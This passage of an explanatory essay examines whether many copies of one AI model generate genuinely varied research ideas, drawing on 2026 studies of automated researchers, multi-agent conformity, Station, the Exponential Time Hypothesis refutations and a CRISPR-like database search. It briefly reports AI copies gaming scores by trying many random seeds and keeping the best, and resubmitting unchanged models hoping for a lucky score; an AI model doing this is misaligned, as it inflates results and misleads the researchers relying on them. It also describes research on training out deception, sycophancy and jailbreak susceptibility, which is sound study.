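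Documents can supply missing facts. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of real AI researchers as contexts. In a pilot, a model received the biographies and paper titles of 24 researchers and proposed one research direction for each. The directions fell into 22 distinct groups. Two pairs of researchers received overlapping directions, which converged on measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The test for a repeat was lenient, since it merged only directions with a similarity of at least 0.8, and the researchers already came from three different fields.

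In a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues measured how similar each direction was to its nearest neighbor. With brief profiles and one direction per researcher, the average similarity was 0.704. It fell to 0.663 when the model read the abstracts of up to 15 of a researcher's papers, wrote several candidate directions, and kept the one that fitted the researcher best. It fell to 0.608 when a program also penalized candidates that resembled directions already chosen for others. More than half of the total drop came from adding this penalty. The rest can't all be attributed to the abstracts, because the model also had more candidates to choose from. Some of the papers may also have been in its training text, in which case their abstracts repeated information it had already learned.

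A measurement is more certain to add new information. Suppose the health charity wants to know whether a clay jar would keep vaccines cold enough in a particular village. The jar cools by evaporation, which works badly in humid air. A persona chosen at random gives no information about the answer, however vividly it describes a villager. A single reading from a humidity meter may settle the question, even if it shows only whether the air is damp or dry, which is at most one bit.

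New information can improve the copies' proposals without increasing the number of separate attempts. If all thousand copies receive the same humidity reading and it shows that the air is damp, they may all abandon the jar for the next most obvious idea. To get both better proposals and more separate attempts, the charity would have to give the copies different evidence, such as readings from different villages or test results from different prototypes.

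## Copies that run experiments or search for proofs

Copies that can run their own experiments can get different evidence without a user supplying it. A copy might build a prototype or train a small model, and the result then enters its context and affects what it tries next. Copies that began with the same prompt can therefore end up trying very different approaches. They can also converge again, because research agents usually read the same literature and often read one another's results.

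### How results separate copies

Suppose the health charity gives each copy a workshop, and every copy starts by building a clay jar. A copy improves its jar if the jar stays cool, and switches to melting salts if it warms up. If each jar has an even chance of passing its test, about half the copies will switch. After three such tests there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of results, and a copy's next idea may depend on which sequence it got.

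Running experiments or searching for proofs makes the copies' attempts more independent only if the copies get different results. If all the workshops are in one humid city, every jar fails and every copy switches to salts. Similarly, a false mathematical statement is false for every copy that tries to prove it. Copies looking for a proof get different results only if they try different steps, but the same weights generate each copy's steps.

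Bad luck can also lead copies to different conclusions, unless they all rely on the same result. Suppose melting salts would make the best cooler, but any first prototype has a 40% chance of failing because of a construction fault. If one of nine copies builds a prototype and the others believe its report, there is a 40% chance that the whole team gives up on salts. If every copy builds its own prototype before reading anyone else's report, the chance that all nine give up is 0.4⁹, or about one in 3,800, but the team has to build nine prototypes instead of one.

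### Nine copies with and without directions

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared two ways of starting a team of copies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

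In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

Each copy worked in its own sandbox, where it could propose ideas, write code, train models and submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked. The copies could also post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. In one team, every copy received a different and deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example carries. The copies in the other team were given no separate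 directions.

The team with directions scored 0.97 after five days. Its nine copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The team without directions scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the copies' ideas into eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. At each step they calculated the entropy of the families that the active copies were working on. With nine copies, the maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, reached when each copy works on a different family. If six copies worked on self-training and the other three each chose a different family, the entropy would be 1.45 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally common families.

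Without directions, the copies soon converged on a few families of methods, particularly self-training, and the entropy collapsed. The directions prevented this and led to good methods of very different kinds. One method, which looked for signs of truth in the strong model's internal states, scored 0.93. Another, which estimated how often the weak teacher was wrong and corrected its labels accordingly, scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. The directions seem to have worked much as personas do, by bringing out approaches that the model rarely chose by default.

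However, Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each setting. They computed 90% confidence bands for the entropy by resampling individual copies, but copies that read one another's posts are not independent observations, so the bands can't show how much a second team would have differed. A second team without directions might have converged on a better method, or taken longer to converge.

The scores are also somewhat inflated. Because submissions were unlimited, copies could tune their methods to the test, and some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. The best method still scored 0.94 on a math task, but only 0.47 on a coding task. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no significant improvement. The human score of 0.23 came from two people tuning existing methods, so it does not measure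 what nine human inventors would have found.

### Identical weights or imitation

The forum makes it hard to tell why the copies without directions converged. Their shared weights might have led each copy to self-training separately. Or one copy might have posted a good result with self-training and the others followed it, as nine human researchers sharing a forum might have done. Running a team without directions or a forum would help separate these explanations, as would comparing the copies' first proposals, made before any of them had posted.

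Some evidence from the development of the experiment suggests that the shared weights contribute to the similarity between the copies' ideas. Before any experiments began, Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas. Claude had no results to imitate, yet the pool was heavily skewed toward certain directions, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it. Wen and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary, and ideas written one after another in the same context could have influenced each other. Still, imitation on the forum is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

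### Human ideas as starting points

A larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. In it, teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers). The copies proposed training methods, trained a model with each for about 30 minutes, and posted the scores to a forum and a leaderboard. Each score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's behavior and perfect behavior that the method closed.

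Two features of this design made the copies more likely to converge. All five read the same literature survey, which other agents had prepared. Each copy also started every new method with a fresh context, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried, so it had less history of its own to build on.

The copies proposed 1,601 methods, and for most behaviors one type of training dominated. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference tuning. Anthropic reports that the copies mostly converged on methods favored in the research literature. The number of attempts slightly overstates the variety, because in 26 cases a copy resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

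Copies did respond to results. On jailbreaks and on a behavior called concealing uncertainty, the teams switched from training on examples to preference tuning about halfway through, once preference tuning was scoring better. But everyone on a team could see the scores, so the members tended to change direction together rather than diverge.

Human researchers can also arrive at the same ideas as the copies. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. For deception, the best human idea and the best method from the copies both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it. The human researcher and the copies could draw on much of the same literature, as people who make simultaneous discoveries often can.

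Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas made better starting points. They began 30 runs with one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

A further test on jailbreaks used 21 teams. Seven had no human idea, seven had one idea that all five copies shared, and seven had a different idea for each copy. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the family mix over a moving window of eleven methods. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families, while teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, so the teams with no human idea didn't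 try a wider range of methods either. Those teams finished with the highest average score, though the difference was within the margin of error.

This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different directions helped a great deal. The August result is more reliable because it comes from seven teams of each kind instead of one. But the starting points also differed. The April directions were vague, while each copy in August was given a complete method that it was told to implement first and could abandon later. Wen and colleagues had found during development that specific ideas worked much worse than vague directions. The most cautious conclusion is that different starting points can keep a team varied, but don't reliably do so when its members can see which method is winning.

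It is less clear whether this narrowing did any harm. Chen and colleagues report that breadth of exploration did not correlate with performance. Averaged over the ten behaviors, entropy stayed at about half its maximum and drifted slightly downward while the best score kept rising. But the best score so far can never fall, and about 80% of the improvement came in the first quarter of a run, when easy gains were still available. A team that stayed more varied might have found more after that.

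In another test, on two behaviors, Chen and colleagues forced the copies away from their usual ideas by allowing a method to proceed only if a judge model rated its surprise above 60 out of 100. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate audit, the surprising method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The copies could find less obvious methods that worked, at least in these two runs. But the judge compared each method with published work, so five copies could all have passed by proposing the same surprising method.

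Sharing results may also be worth the loss of variety. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They treat this as only suggestive, because scores from repeat runs under the same conditions differed by more than that.

### Thirty copies comparing answers

An experiment must run the same copies with and without contact to separate the effects of communication from those of identical weights. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks much simpler than research. The copies first answered a question separately and then revised their answers twice. In one version, each copy saw the other copies' answers before revising. In another, it saw only its own earlier answer. In a third, it saw answers to unrelated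 questions, to check whether any additional text would have the same effect.

Bertalanič and Fortuna express the variety of the answers as an effective team size, calculated like the effective number of ideas. They fitted a curve to the results based on the formula for effective sample size, in which the correlation between copies is c × N^(−β) and N is the number of copies. If β is zero, adding copies never raises the effective team size above 1/c. The table gives the effective team sizes for 30 copies, calculated from their fitted curves.

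| What a copy saw before revising | Math word problems | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Its own earlier answer | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| The other copies' answers | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On the math problems, 30 copies that had never communicated gave the equivalent of fewer than five different answers, and communication reduced this to fewer than two. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely before communicating that there was little variety to reduce.

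Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the convergence with a simple model of conformity. In each round, a copy in the minority sees the answers of k other copies, and each answer that matches the most common one has a probability α of making it switch to that answer. When most copies already agree, each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by (1 − α)^k, leaving a fraction (1 − α)^(kt) after t rounds. This fraction depends only on the product kt, so seeing four answers in one round has about the same effect as seeing one answer in each of four rounds. If α is 10% and kt is 12, 28% of the original disagreement remains.

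The results roughly fitted this pattern. Among ten copies working on the math problems, agreement was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the product was 2, and between 0.66 and 0.69 when it was 12. By this account, letting copies communicate less often will delay their convergence but not prevent it.

Mixing models from three companies reduced the convergence. On the math problems, the limit on effective team size under full communication rose from about 1.8 to 2.9.

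The lost variety had little value on these tasks. A single copy solved about 10% of the math problems, and the team's majority answer was correct on 26% to 28%, whether or not the copies had seen one another's answers. Most of the additional answers from separate copies were wrong. In invention, a minority idea is more likely to be worth keeping, because a problem can have many good solutions and the most popular one may not be the best.

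### A community of different models

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to stop agents from abandoning their own lines of research too early. Their system, Station, simulates a small scientific community. New agents work alone for 20 steps and can then read one another's papers and exchange messages. Each agent must submit a research proposal to a supervising agent and stay with it for a fixed period. Every 50 steps, each agent must also stop and consider whether its work would interest human researchers.

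Du and Chung took research questions from three recent conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a central agent delegates work to others, rediscovered 15.4%. Another research system, AI Scientist-v2, rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on which model it ran.

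This result is weak evidence about identical copies, because Station's six agents used three different models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5), and Du and Chung did not run Station with six copies of one model. On one task, they removed the supervisor and the periodic reflection, which lowered the share of findings from 75.8% to 57.9%. No other system exceeded 19.2% on that task, so most of Station's lead must come from something other than these two features, such as the mixture of models, the early isolation or the freedom to choose a direction.

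Even in this mixed team, agents with different weights shared weaknesses in judging which questions were worth asking. They favored questions that were easy to investigate, especially those with a number to improve. One task asked whether a game-playing program forms plans, and the agents never discovered that it plans in both directions. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5.

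Station's agents also made discoveries they had not been assigned to rediscover. In one task, they studied how a model can pass a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model trained only on lists of numbers. They found that the effect is strongest with an intermediate number of adjustable weights, and traced it to a few directions of change within those weights. Human researchers independently reported the same two findings at about the same time. The agents then found a way to restore the effect where it had failed, and Du and Chung believe this method is new.

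### Two refutations of one hypothesis

Mathematics and theoretical computer science provide stronger evidence that AI models can discover what people have missed. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had proposed in 1999 and used ever since to argue that other problems are hard.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Checking every combination of n variables takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind: there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps whose exponent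 grows only in proportion to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any constant c, which refutes the hypothesis. But it falls very slowly, so the result has no immediate practical use. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and clauses, the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search.

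Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm also differs in that it counts the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists, and it works for conditions of any fixed length. Despite these differences, the two algorithms could depend on the same central idea, much as Darwin's and Wallace's accounts of natural selection did.

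Two companies succeeded within days of each other, which suggests that the problem came within reach of the leading models at about the same time. If each company's model had an independent 1% chance of finding a refutation in a given month, both would succeed in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. The models may also have had access to some of the same recent material. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems on October 6, and Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on October 16, according to Anthropic's paper. As when several people make the same discovery, the coincidence alone can't show how independent the attempts were.

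The refutations are good evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat what people already know. Nobody had managed to refute the hypothesis in 27 years, so whatever kept human researchers from the answer did not stop the models. The refutations also support Amodei's suggestion that skill may matter more than variety, at least where a proof checker can check whether an argument is correct.

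However, a successful proof doesn't show how much the copies of a model differed. If each run had a 90% chance of finding a proof, a second copy would hardly be needed. If each run had a one in 10,000 chance, a single copy would almost certainly fail, but 10,000 copies would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The published proof could look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require knowing how many runs each company made, how many succeeded, and whether the successful runs found the same argument.

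Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the manuscripts in OpenAI's October 6 release solved 372 major open problems, including the unique games conjecture, and that these were under 10% of the problems the AI had been given, so it attempted more than 3,700. Some of the unsolved problems could probably be solved with more attempts. Others may fall in blind spots that all the copies share, or be too hard for any current model or person. A count of solved problems can't distinguish these groups, but the results of repeated attempts at each problem could.

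Copies also helped check the Exponential Time Hypothesis proofs. Both companies used Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, quoting Anthropic's paper, that AI models wrote the company's Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. Lean doesn't rely on the copies' judgment, so a blind spot they share can't get a false step past it. But a shared blind spot could hide a mismatch between the formal statement and the one in the printed paper, which Anthropic also used AI models to compare. Outside the companies, Szeider examined the formal statement of OpenAI's result and found it correct, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also posted simpler proofs.

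### Dividing a search

Some discoveries need many workers but very few separate ideas. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years for one agent working nonstop.

A database is easy to divide. If each of 950 agents examines a different part, every agent does useful work, even if all of them would judge any given sequence the same way. Amodei describes this kind of parallel work.

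The agents' similarity still affects what such a search can find. A human biologist might notice an odd sequence because it resembles something from an old project on soil bacteria. If the agents all have the same idea of what makes a sequence interesting, they will all overlook the same kinds of sequence, and dividing the database more finely won't help.

People may also have influenced this search. According to CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as one in unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

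As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Biologists once didn't know what CRISPR does, either. Searching more sequences can turn up more such systems, but someone still has to think of a use for them.
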